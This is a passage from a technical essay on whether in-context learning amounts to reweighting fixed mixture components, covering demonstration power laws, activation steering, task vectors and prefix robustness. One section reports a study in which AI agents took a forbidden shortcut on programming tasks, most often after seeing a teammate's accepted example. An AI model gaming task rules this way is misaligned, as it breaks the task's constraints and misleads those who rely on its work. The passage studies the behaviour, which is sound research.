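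Anil and colleagues suggest that part of a transformer could average a signal from each demonstration and use the result to answer the query, rather than add up evidence. The variance of an average of k signals is proportional to 1/k, and the expected behaviour approaches its limit at the same rate. In such a network, each demonstration has less effect as k grows, and the log odds level off instead of growing without limit. Arora and colleagues object that this mechanism explains only the flattening at high k, while the curves for real models are also flat at low k.

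Small networks seem to learn less from later demonstrations than they could. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained transformers to predict the values of unknown functions from noisy examples, and compared them with the best possible Bayesian predictor. The networks needed about 10% more examples than the ideal predictor to reach an easy accuracy target, and about 45% more for the hardest targets. Since the ideal predictor was tested on the same functions with the same noise, the shortfall comes from the networks rather than the task. Unfamiliar prompt lengths do not fully explain it either, because it began within the 50 examples used in training.

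Telling these explanations apart in a language model first requires a separate curve for each task, and ideally for each query. If each curve is a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic axis for the gap only, and the slopes differ, then the power law comes from averaging. If the individual curves bend as well, averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

A more direct test would compare how much one demonstration changes the log odds on its own with how much the same demonstration changes them after fifty others. With two components and exact independence, the two changes are equal, even if demonstrations differ in strength. Calculating them requires converting each measured probability P into a weight, w = (P − b) / (a − b), so it depends on good estimates of the floor b and the ceiling a.

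A smaller change after fifty demonstrations could mean that the demonstrations depend on one another within a component, or that there is a large family of independent components, as with the coins. In the order test from the previous section, an order effect among plain observations would show that dependence is at least part of the problem.

### A single example in current models

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the beginning of the curve in recent models. AI agents worked on programming tasks whose rules forbade a shortcut, and they could see whether teammates had taken it and had their work accepted. Each rate below comes from 78 agents. The changes in log odds use the rate as the weight on A, which is correct if A always takes the shortcut and B never does.

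| Model | No example | One | Three | Log odds added by the first | Added by each later one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 3.4 | cannot be calculated |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The first example multiplied the odds by about 7 for Terra and 62 for GPT-4.1. Later examples apparently added far less, which either a failure of independence or a ceiling on the rate could explain. If A takes the shortcut 68% of the time and B never does, a constant factor of 2.9 per example reproduces Terra's three rates. With a ceiling of 94%, a constant factor of 4.6 does the same for GPT-4.1. Measuring Terra's rate after two examples would hardly show which explanation is right, because constant evidence predicts about 67%, shrinking evidence predicts about 63%, and the standard error with 78 agents is over 5 points.

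The first example may also have had an effect that reweighting does not describe. Vaid suggests that agents may have taken it as permission, since they were less likely to copy the same work when it was labeled as rejected. Vaid also suggests that it may have given the agents a working method. In that case, an agent that could not find the shortcut on its own would have gained an ability from the prompt, which would be a change within a component.

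Claude Opus 5.5 never took the shortcut in 84 cases with an accepted example in context, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. If the rate without an example were one in a million, adding 4 to the log odds would raise it only to about 55 in a million, a change that would almost certainly go undetected in 84 trials.

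## Demonstrations compared with direct steering of activations

In the theory, demonstrations change a model's answers by shifting mixture weights, which an experimenter does not see. Activation steering changes the network's activations directly, without changing the prompt. If both methods only shift weight between components, a given change to the activations should have the same effect as a definite number of demonstrations.

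### Steering by difference of means

A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector, for every token. To steer a model towards French, one can collect texts that end in French answers and matching texts that end in English ones. One runs the model on all of them, records the last token's activation vector at one chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

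d = (mean activation for French) − (mean activation for English)

Whatever the two sets share cancels out. While the model processes a new prompt, one then adds m·d to its activation v at the same layer. A positive magnitude m pushes towards French and a negative one towards English.

The case for a simple effect on the log odds rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The log odds of component A against component B are then u·v plus a constant, where u is a fixed vector and u·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. After steering,

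u·(v + m·d) = u·v + m·(u·d)

The extra term does not contain v, so steering should add the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt.

### One formula for both methods

A shift that is the same for every prompt acts like a change in the odds before any evidence arrives. Bigelow and colleagues, in a March 2026 revision of their paper, therefore treat steering as changing the prior odds and demonstrations as adding evidence:

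log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, m is the steering magnitude, and each unit of magnitude adds a to the log odds. Without steering or demonstrations, the log odds are b = ln(λ / (1 − λ)). The first demonstration adds γ, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the additions from later demonstrations shrink. If α = 0, every demonstration adds γ, as the exact assumptions require. If α = 0.5, the second, third and fourth demonstrations together add as much as the first. The same S-shaped curve as in the previous section converts the log odds to the probability of the behaviour.

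(An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign. Under the usual definition of the S-shaped function, it would make demonstrations reduce the behaviour they show. The final formula, given here, has the sign that fits the results.)

Bayes' rule accounts for the sum of prior and evidence but not for α, which Bigelow and colleagues added to match the power laws that others had measured for long prompts.

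The two components have equal weight when the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = ( −(a·m + b) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

The table gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach the crossover when b = −6.9 (a starting weight of about one in a thousand) and γ = 2.

| α | Steering subtracts 3.45 | No steering | Steering adds 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 12 | 3.0 |
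| 0.75 | 717 | 142 | 8.9 |

Adding 3.45 through steering halves the deficit that demonstrations have to make up. This halves the number of demonstrations needed when α = 0, but divides it by four when α = 0.5 and by sixteen when α = 0.75. The same amount of steering replaces more demonstrations when the effect of each additional demonstration shrinks faster.

Effects that add in log odds do not add in probability. With α = 0.5, three demonstrations alone raise the behaviour from 0.1% to about 3%, as does steering alone when it adds 3.45 to the log odds. Together they raise it to 50%, which someone who had tested each method separately would probably not expect.

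### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five questionnaires about traits that the model normally disclaims, such as believing that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire had 1,000 statements, and the model answered Yes or No to whether it would say each one. Yes matched the trait for half of the statements and No for the other half, so always answering Yes would match the trait only half the time. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. For each combination of prompt length and steering magnitude, the researchers averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts. This produced 725 averages per questionnaire, to which they fitted the formula's four parameters, a, b, γ and α.

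They then left out a few neighbouring magnitudes at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98, averaged over the questionnaires, and 0.97 for the crossover points. The formula also did well elsewhere:

| Model or task | Correlation, all conditions | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
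| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits the model already tends to claim | 0.87 | not given |
| Sentiment labels with permuted meanings | 0.96 | not given |

The sentiment task had three labels, and the demonstrations gave each label the meaning of another. The model needed many more demonstrations for this task than for the questionnaires. The 70B model, by contrast, began to match the traits after only a few. These models all date from 2024.

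The figure of 0.98 was easier to reach than it sounds. Most of the missing magnitudes had measured neighbours on both sides, and the fit already included data for every number of demonstrations. Where the behaviour is close to 0% or 100%, almost any S-curve with the right crossover point will match. The crossover points are therefore the better test.

The formula also has limits. It covers only two concepts, a trait and its absence. Bigelow and colleagues report that it fits averages better than individual results, and averaging over 100 random prompts hides order effects and differences between queries, where violations of the exact assumptions would appear. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. At large magnitudes, the models that did respond returned to answering at chance, even after many demonstrations, so log odds are linear in activations only over a limited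 range.

One result is harder to reconcile with the formula. Researchers usually compute a steering vector from single questions and answers. When Bigelow and colleagues computed it from prompts that already contained demonstrations, and scaled it to the same length, it steered less well. Its direction also changed abruptly once the prompt contained one demonstration. They have no explanation, but perhaps the direction that separates A's answers from B's depends on the earlier text, in which case no single d would be right for every prompt.

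### Why the fit does not establish context-robustness

The fit supports reweighting because one value of γ worked for all steering magnitudes. If steering changed how much each demonstration counts, different magnitudes would need different values of γ.

It is much weaker evidence that each component ignores context. The formula sets the probability of the behaviour equal to the weight of A, which assumes that A always shows the behaviour and B never does. With a single Yes-or-No measure, as with the count of French answers, we cannot distinguish a change in the weights from a change inside B. The fitted α could also reflect dependence between demonstrations within a component.

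In the last step of a transformer, the log odds of one token against another are a linear function of the final activation. If demonstrations and steering each added a fixed vector to that activation, their effects would add in log odds even without mixture components. The questionnaires rule out the crudest version of this, a constant push towards Yes, because half of the statements needed a No, but a less crude version could still be true.

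A stricter test would match the two methods on one measure and compare them on others. If both methods only shift weight between the same two components, then when they produce the same share of French answers, they must also produce the same share of short answers.

### Replacing demonstrations with a vector

If demonstrations only set a weight that is the same for every query, a network could reduce them to a compact signal without using the query. Two studies from 2023 looked for such a signal.

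Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as naming a country's capital. They put an unrelated dummy query after the demonstrations and copied the activation at the final arrow, the symbol just before the answer. They then ran the model on the real query without demonstrations, replacing the arrow's activation with the copy, or task vector. The models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy with the vector and only 10–20% without it, even though the vector could not contain anything about the real query. When the prompt demonstrated one task and the inserted vector came from another, LLaMA mostly followed the vector, with 77% to 95% accuracy on the vector's task.

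Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the task was no longer clear. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from correct demonstrations and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that helped most. Because the averages cover many queries, the vector carries no information about any particular one. Without demonstrations, it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B and from 5.5% to 57.5% in the smaller GPT-J, counting only queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations. A vector for opposites also raised GPT-J's accuracy in ordinary sentences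 from under 3% to between 46% and 68%.

These results fit the idea of selection well. A bare prompt such as "France →" does not specify the task, and a vector that identifies the task restores much of the performance. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that vectors for the same task become more alike, and vectors for different tasks move further apart, as the number of demonstrations grows. This is what one would expect if the weight were settling on one component.

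### Where a fixed vector falls short

Later tests are less favourable. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compared probability distributions over the labels as well as accuracy. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks, and what share of the improvement from up to 30 demonstrations each substitute recovered.

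| Substitute for the demonstrations | Accuracy | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 0% |
| One fixed vector, added at the final layer | 55.7% | below zero |
| Function vector | 66.8% | 17% |
| Task vector | 70.8% | 38% |
| Vector computed from the query's own activation | 75.2% | 61% |
| Actual demonstrations | 82.7% | 100% |

The fixed vector in the second row is the average change that demonstrations made to the final activation. Steering with it was worse than not steering at all, and gave a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.694 from the behaviour with real demonstrations. Letting the vector depend on the query through a linear map cut the divergence to 0.147.

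A mixture also predicts that a fixed vector at the final layer will fail to reproduce the effect of demonstrations, so this failure is not evidence against the mixture. Even in a mixture, the effect of demonstrations can depend on the query. For one film review, A may favour "positive" and B "negative", while for another review they may favour the opposite labels. Moving weight from B to A should then make "positive" more likely for the first review and less likely for the second. A fixed vector at the final layer pushes both the same way, because no later layer can combine it with the review.

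The linear map is the same for every query, so the demonstrations still reduce to something that does not depend on the query. But for this model the map is a matrix of about 17 million numbers, while a two-component mixture has only one weight. A matrix that large could describe changes within the components as easily as changes in their weights.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the originals. In a simplified linear transformer, one demonstration can only produce a rank-one map, which sends every input to a point on the same line. Such a map cannot turn both x into y and y into x unless y equals x or −x. This predicts that task vectors will do poorly on two-way tasks, such as switching each letter to the opposite case. The original LLaMA 7B switched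 case perfectly with ten demonstrations but scored 55% with a task vector, often producing the right letter in the wrong case. Task vectors scored much higher on copying (98%) and opposites (73%), which correspond to the exceptions y = x and y = −x.

Reweighting can account for this task because "switch the case" can be a component like any other. The failure is evidence that a single vector does not completely summarize the demonstrations. Results on newer models also vary with the method. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors, unlike task vectors, did not yet work without demonstrations on Google's Gemma 3 models.

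### How separate demonstrations combine inside the network

The exact theory requires each demonstration to contribute a fixed amount, regardless of what surrounds it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this inside Gemma 2 2B and several other small models. They extracted a function vector for each example by letting the final token attend only to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors accounted for at least 87% of the variation in the full prompt's vector on average, which is close to what a theory of added evidence would predict.

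An example's weight in the sum depends on the other examples in the prompt, even though the contributions still combine by addition. Wang and colleagues used some prompts that mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones, such as "Put" becoming "put", which fits both the past tense and plain copying. They compared the normal model with one in which examples could not attend to one another. In one ten-example task, three clear examples received 32% of the relevant attention when the examples were isolated and 61% when they were not. Attention weights within a head also have a fixed total, which fits the averaging mechanism that Anil and colleagues suggested.

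The query usually mattered less. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the query mainly changed the total attention the examples received, while replacing the examples changed which ones the model favoured. These effects were reversed in tasks about capital letters, and ordinary tasks showed no consistent pattern.

A single number may also not be enough to describe what demonstrations do. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) replaced demonstrations in image question answering with two learned vectors. On two benchmarks, the "context" vector alone raised the share of prompts on which the correct answer was the most likely of the possible answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. But the model almost never produced that answer on one benchmark, and did so only about a tenth of the time on the other, because the most likely next token was usually not an answer. The "readout" vector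 fixed this. With the readout vector alone, the model wrongly said yes to 45% of the yes-or-no questions whose answer was no. Adding the context vector cut this to 26%, left correct yeses near 80%, and increased attention to the image. Demonstrations may thus affect the form of an answer and the handling of the query separately. A mixture would need more than two components to represent this.

### Signals that form before the query

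A transformer of this kind cannot look ahead, so what it has computed by the end of the prefix cannot depend on the query. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Stories in Space* to study how Llama 3.1 8B follows a story. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 on a range of emotions and genres, including how happy, sad or frightening it was. Separately, they recorded the model's activations on the story text alone. A linear formula fitted to those activations predicted the ratings on new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

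Much of what determines the answer is therefore present before the question appears. A successful prediction does not prove that the model uses this information, so the researchers also steered the model. Pushing along the predictive direction at one layer had almost no effect on the ratings, because later layers undid the change. Pushing at several successive layers changed the ratings, as did using a difference-of-means vector at a single layer.

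Steering towards one concept also changed the ratings for others. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and concepts closer together in the model's ratings affected each other more. The formula for demonstrations and steering covers only one concept and its absence, so it cannot represent these side effects. A version for many related concepts would need to specify how steering towards each one changes the odds of all the others.

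The story ratings do not test context-robustness, since the answer to a question about a story should change when the story does. *Stories in Space* does not assume context-robustness either. It writes the answer's probability within a concept as P(answer | concept, prompt), so earlier text can change the answer even when the concept is fixed. The earlier steering paper uses P(answer | concept), with the prompt affecting only the concept's weight.

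## When demonstrations change what a component says

Under context-robustness, a prefix changes only the weights of two fixed distributions, and a weighted average of two numbers always lies between them. For any prefix p, query x and answer y, the two-component model therefore requires

min( A(y | x), B(y | x) ) ≤ P(y | p, x) ≤ max( A(y | x), B(y | x) )

This is the sharpest prediction of context-robustness, and it depends on no other assumption. It holds for any λ and Δ, whether or not requests carry evidence, and even if the model weighs the evidence badly. The same limits apply to sets of answers. In the original example, French answers have a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 90%.

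A and B usually can't be measured separately, but an answer's probability on the query alone limits how likely A can make it. Under request-independence, P(y | x) is at least λ · A(y | x), so A(y | x) is at most P(y | x) / λ. Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 on the query alone and 0.90 after some prefix. Under the same assumption, some component must give that answer a probability of at least 0.90 on the query alone, so its starting weight is at most about 0.11%.

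### A locker code and a new rule

Facts in the prompt can easily make the prediction wrong. Suppose a demonstration mentions that Marta's locker code is 4172, and the query asks for the code. Given the query alone, the French and English components have no information about the code, so each gives 4172 a probability of about one in 10,000. After the demonstration, any competent model gives it a probability close to 1. No weighting of the two original components can produce such a high probability, so at least one of them must have changed.

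Splitting the components can rescue the assumption, with one component for every possible code in each language, or 20,000 in all. A component for 4172 gives that answer with probability 1 both before and after the demonstration, which only raises the component's weight. The fit is now perfect, but adding a second person's code raises the number of components to 200 million. The endpoints for any question about a code are now 0 and 1, so no result could fall outside them. For codes, the assumption now predicts only that the order of the demonstrations should not matter. The prediction about language still rules out some results, as long as every French component answers in French 90% of the time.

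A new rule is a less extreme case, because one component can cover many queries. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 pairs of two-digit numbers joined by an undefined symbol. In every demonstration the answer was the sum plus one. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the plain sum and how often it followed the new rule.

| Demonstrations | Plain sum | Sum plus one | Anything else |
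|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With no demonstrations, GPT-4 often asked what the operation was. As demonstrations were added, the plain sum became more common and then rarer. Two fixed components cannot produce this pattern if every demonstration favours the same one, because each answer's probability would move in only one direction. Three components could, if one outputs a request for clarification, one outputs the sum, and one outputs the sum plus 1. But a single arithmetic component that learned to add the extra 1 from the demonstrations would also fit these percentages.

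Lin and Lee's conference poster reports results for a similar prompt with an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. After three demonstrations of the same rule, the model gave "5 @ 8" a 93.05% probability of being 13 and a 0.59% probability of being 14. Thirty more demonstrations raised the probability of 14 to 66.44%. A different prompt gave about 80 examples of a rule that reversed the usual order of powers, so that 4 @ 3 meant 3⁴. GPT-4o still answered 25 for 5 @ 2 instead of 32. A model may therefore fail to learn even a simple new rule from a large number of demonstrations.

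### Components that move

Lin and Lee also analyse a model in which demonstrations change both the weights and the components, and in which one can calculate each effect exactly. Each task is a line, y = w·x plus random noise, and the examples in a prompt all share one slope w. A component is a group of similar tasks, whose slopes follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ_w². The noise has variance σ_y². In one dimension, k examples move the component's mean to

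m′ = (m + r · Σ xᵢyᵢ) / (1 + r · Σ xᵢ²), where r = σ_w² / σ_y²

Take a component with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and let the noise variance be 1, so that r = 0.25. Suppose that four examples all have x = 1 and their answers average 2. Then Σ xᵢyᵢ is 8, Σ xᵢ² is 4, and

m′ = (1 + 0.25 × 8) / (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 3 / 2 = 1.5

For a query with x = 1, the component predicts 1 without the examples and 1.5 with them. The new prediction lies between the component's own mean and the value that fits the examples.

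Both effects appear together if we add a component with mean −1 and give the two components equal starting weights. The table compares components of variance 0.25 with fixed components, which have variance zero, for examples that again average 2. The log odds are for the positive component against the negative one.

| Examples | Log odds, variance 0.25 | Positive component's mean | Prediction | Log odds, fixed components | Prediction, fixed components |
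|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 12.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 64 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 15.1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 256 | 1.00 |

The endpoint rule prevents the fixed components from ever predicting more than 1, but the movable components exceed 1 after a single example. The movable components' log odds also grow more slowly and never pass 16, because both components adapt to the same examples and become harder to tell apart. The exact theorem uses context-robustness both to add up evidence and to determine the final behaviour, and both uses therefore fail here.

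A component is context-robust in the limit where its variance, σ_w², goes to zero, because r is then zero and the mean doesn't move. If the variance is positive, enough examples will move the mean. When every input is 1, the mean moves halfway to the examples' average after σ_y² / σ_w² examples. With σ_y² = 1, that is 4 examples for a component variance of 0.25 and 100 for a variance of 0.01.

(As with the locker codes, making every possible slope its own component would turn this movement back into reweighting.)

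Lin and Lee call the effect of demonstrations task retrieval when it comes mainly from reweighting the components, and task learning when it comes mainly from movement of the components themselves. Their model accounts for correct demonstrations making a model worse at first. GPT-3, for example, scored 76.2% without demonstrations on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. In one of their simulations, the inputs resemble those of the wrong component. By their formulas, each example's input favours the wrong component by 2 units of log odds on average, while its answer favours the right one by only 1. More examples therefore increase the wrong component's weight, and if the components were fixed, the error would never come back down. It does come down after about 32 examples because the components have started to move. In a real model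 such as GPT-3, though, a third fixed component might explain the recovery just as well.

### Training on few tasks or many

A network's ability to go beyond reweighting seems to depend on how many tasks it was trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regressions with eight inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. Each prompt used a slope vector from a fixed list, whose length ranged from a few vectors to about a million. They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One reweights the slopes on the list, so it can predict only with weighted averages of them. The other is ridge regression, which fits a slope to the examples and is optimal if any slope could occur.

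Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the reweighting predictor and did badly on new slopes. With more tasks, they became more like ridge regression. The effect of training on more data from the same tasks reversed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). From about a thousand tasks up to that threshold, more data made the networks less like ridge regression. Above it, more data made them more like ridge regression, even though this gave a higher loss on the training tasks than reweighting could achieve.

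Raventós and colleagues also replaced each slope on the list with a small normal distribution, which gives components that can move, as in Lin and Lee's model. The networks still did better on new tasks than this mixture, even when its distributions had the best possible width. So the networks had not simply memorised the list imprecisely.

The threshold rose only moderately with problem size, to about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 inputs and 2¹⁶ for 32. A list would have to grow exponentially to cover the possible slopes equally well. This makes it more plausible that language models can learn tasks unlike any in their training data, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text.

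### Which strategy a network settles on

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would ever choose the strategy with the higher training loss. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task of predicting balls drawn from urns. In all three, a network's predictions were close to a blend of a memorizing predictor M, which reweights the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor G, which allows for any task:

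prediction = s · M + (1 − s) · G

The log odds of M over G are a loss term minus a complexity term. The loss term is M's advantage on the training data, which is weighted more heavily as training goes on. The complexity term reflects the information needed to store every task, and it dominates early. A network may therefore generalize at first and memorize later. With three fitted parameters per setting, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions and matched 92% of their classifications.

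This account conflicts with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, and they predict that the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. That time could become infinite if the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. They also found wider networks memorized more.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both pictures. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each of ten states depends only on the state before it. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them. Networks trained on more first learned to predict chains outside the training set, then gradually lost this ability as they memorized the training set. The loss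 came later as the number of chains grew, and extrapolation suggests it would never occur above about 7,000 chains. Both thresholds are specific to this small network. Slowing the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the lower threshold, and speeding up memorization raised it tenfold.

In this network, selecting a known chain and learning an unknown one were different computations that used different circuits. To recognise a known chain, the network averaged information about neighbouring states into a single vector, and a later layer combined this vector with the current state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the predictions followed the other chain. The vector mainly encoded how likely each known chain was, as a set of mixture weights does. To predict an unknown chain, the network looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the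 current state.

### Recognition and learning in language models

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate task recognition from task learning in the older models GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. On 16 classification datasets, they compared demonstrations with correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as numbers or letters. Abstract labels give no hint of the task, so a model has to work out from the demonstrations what each label means. Random labels can only help a model through task recognition, and with them performance stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

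Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might handle abstract labels by mapping them back to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. With two classes and the labels 0 and 1, there are only two mappings, so two fixed components, one for each mapping, would be enough. The experiment is better evidence that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels than that their components change.

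Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in individual attention heads. They scored each head in Llama 3 8B on recognition, by how strongly it pushed the output towards the set of possible labels, and on learning, by how well it favoured the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score and tested the model with eight demonstrations, averaging over seven datasets. Disabling the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads cut that share by only about 10%, but cut accuracy by about 30%.

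When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, disabling the recognition heads did little further harm to accuracy, but disabling the learning heads still reduced it. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstrations' texts, which left no mapping to learn, the reverse was true. Recognition here means finding the set of labels, which is narrower than selecting a component. Still, because researchers can disable the two parts of this process separately, a single mixture weight would summarize it poorly.

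### Beyond the training tasks

If every training slope is a vector of length 1, no weighted average of them can equal a new vector of length 1. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on slopes from part of a sphere and tested them on slopes from the opposite side. Some networks only fitted their training tasks, some also handled new tasks from the same region, and some handled the opposite side as well. Success on the opposite side depended on both the number of training tasks and how widely they were spread.

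Choosing training data may also involve a trade-off between selection and learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that distributions with heavier tails, in which extreme tasks are less rare, help a model select the right task but make it generalize less well when training data is limited.

Learning from context remained hard for large models at the start of 2026. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of 1,899 realistic tasks that require new knowledge supplied in the prompt. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Newer models have since replaced it, so the figure is dated. A model that could only select among a few known behaviours should solve very few such tasks, but a low score alone is not enough to tell whether a model failed to learn the new material or to apply it.

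### When selection is a fair approximation

Selection is a fair approximation if the demonstrations identify which component applies before they shift that component much. In the regression example, suppose the positive component starts with 1% of the weight and the examples again average 2. If the components have a variance of 0.01, two examples raise its weight above 95% and move its mean only from 1 to 1.02. If the variance is 0.25, it takes four examples to reach 95%, and they move the mean to 1.5. Enough examples also shift a narrow component. With a variance of 0.01, 100 examples would move the mean to 1.5.

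The movement also depends on how typical the demonstrations are. If the examples averaged 1, the component's mean would stay at 1 no matter how many there were. Ordinary French answers should therefore shift a French component less than unusually short or formal ones.

The approximation also requires that the answer to the query not depend on facts or rules that appear only in the prompt, so it suits the language or format of an answer better than its content. The same prompt can meet this requirement for one measurement and not for another. For example, a reply giving Marta's locker code may be in French at the rate that fixed components predict, even though the digits come from the demonstration.

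The theory still needs a small number of components specified in advance. A component for "add, then add 1" is a reasonable hypothesis if someone then tests it on new pairs of numbers, but it predicts nothing about the next unfamiliar rule.

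## When a prefix leaves the answer to a query unchanged

Most of the experiments so far used prefixes that should change the answer. Context-robustness also implies a prediction about text unrelated to the query, which can be tested without estimating λ, Δ or the components.

### The prediction for a neutral prefix

Once the model has read a prefix p and a query x, the weight of component A depends on the prompt only through

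A(p, x) / B(p, x) = ( A(p) / B(p) ) · ( A(x | p) / B(x | p) )

Suppose that both components give the prefix the same probability, and that the prefix does not change how likely either of them finds the query. The first ratio is then 1 and the second is A(x) / B(x), so the weights are the same as for the query alone. Context-robustness keeps the answers within each component the same as well, and therefore

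P(y | p, x) = P(y | x)

for every answer y. The argument works for any number of components and any length of prefix. It doesn't need request-independence either, because the query can carry evidence as long as it carries the same evidence after the prefix.

A prefix is neutral if it meets these conditions. Text unrelated to the query often isn't neutral. A chapter of an English novel has no bearing on a chemistry question, but it raises the weight of the English component relative to the French one, so it should make a French answer less likely. The evidence can also be too faint to notice. If each of 10,000 tokens adds an average of only 0.0007 to the log odds of A, the total is 7, which is enough to raise A's weight from a thousandth to about half.

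A change after unrelated text therefore doesn't refute context-robustness by itself. But reweighting leaves a recognisable pattern. With two components and request-independence, the change in the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct | p, x) − P(correct | x) = (w − λ) · ( A(correct | x) − B(correct | x) )

where w is A's weight after the prefix. Only the first factor depends on the prefix, and only the second depends on the query. If one question changes twice as much as another after some prefix, it must do so after every other prefix too. Across many questions, the changes after any two prefixes that shift the weight should have a correlation of +1 or −1, apart from sampling noise.

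### Measuring agreement

The prediction covers the whole distribution over answers. Most experiments measure something narrower.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | Accuracy with the prefix minus accuracy without it | Gains and losses that cancel |
| Share of answers flipped | Fraction of queries whose most likely answer changes | Changes in probability that leave the same answer on top |
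| Instability | Average size of the change in the probability of a correct answer, ignoring its sign | One wrong answer replacing another |
| Change in log probability | Log of one answer's probability with the prefix, minus the log without it | Changes among the other answers |
| Divergence | Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions | Nothing, since it is zero only if they are identical |

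Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and adding a prefix makes 40 of the right answers wrong and 40 of the wrong ones right. Accuracy is still 80%, although at least 80 answers have changed. Up to 400 answers could switch between right and wrong without changing accuracy.

Random sampling causes the opposite problem, because it can make a prefix with no effect appear to have one. If a model gets a question right half the time, and someone draws 20 answers with such a prefix and 20 without, the two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. A fair test has to subtract this chance difference from the observed one.

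### Meaningless text before a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran such a test on eight models and four sets of difficult questions. Their prefixes were 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of three to eight letters). For each question, they drew 20 answers without a prefix and 20 more spread over ten different prefixes. They then measured the difference between the two sets of answers and subtracted the difference that sampling alone would produce. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with the models answering without a separate reasoning stage. The last three columns are in percentage points.

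| Model | Accuracy without prefix | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
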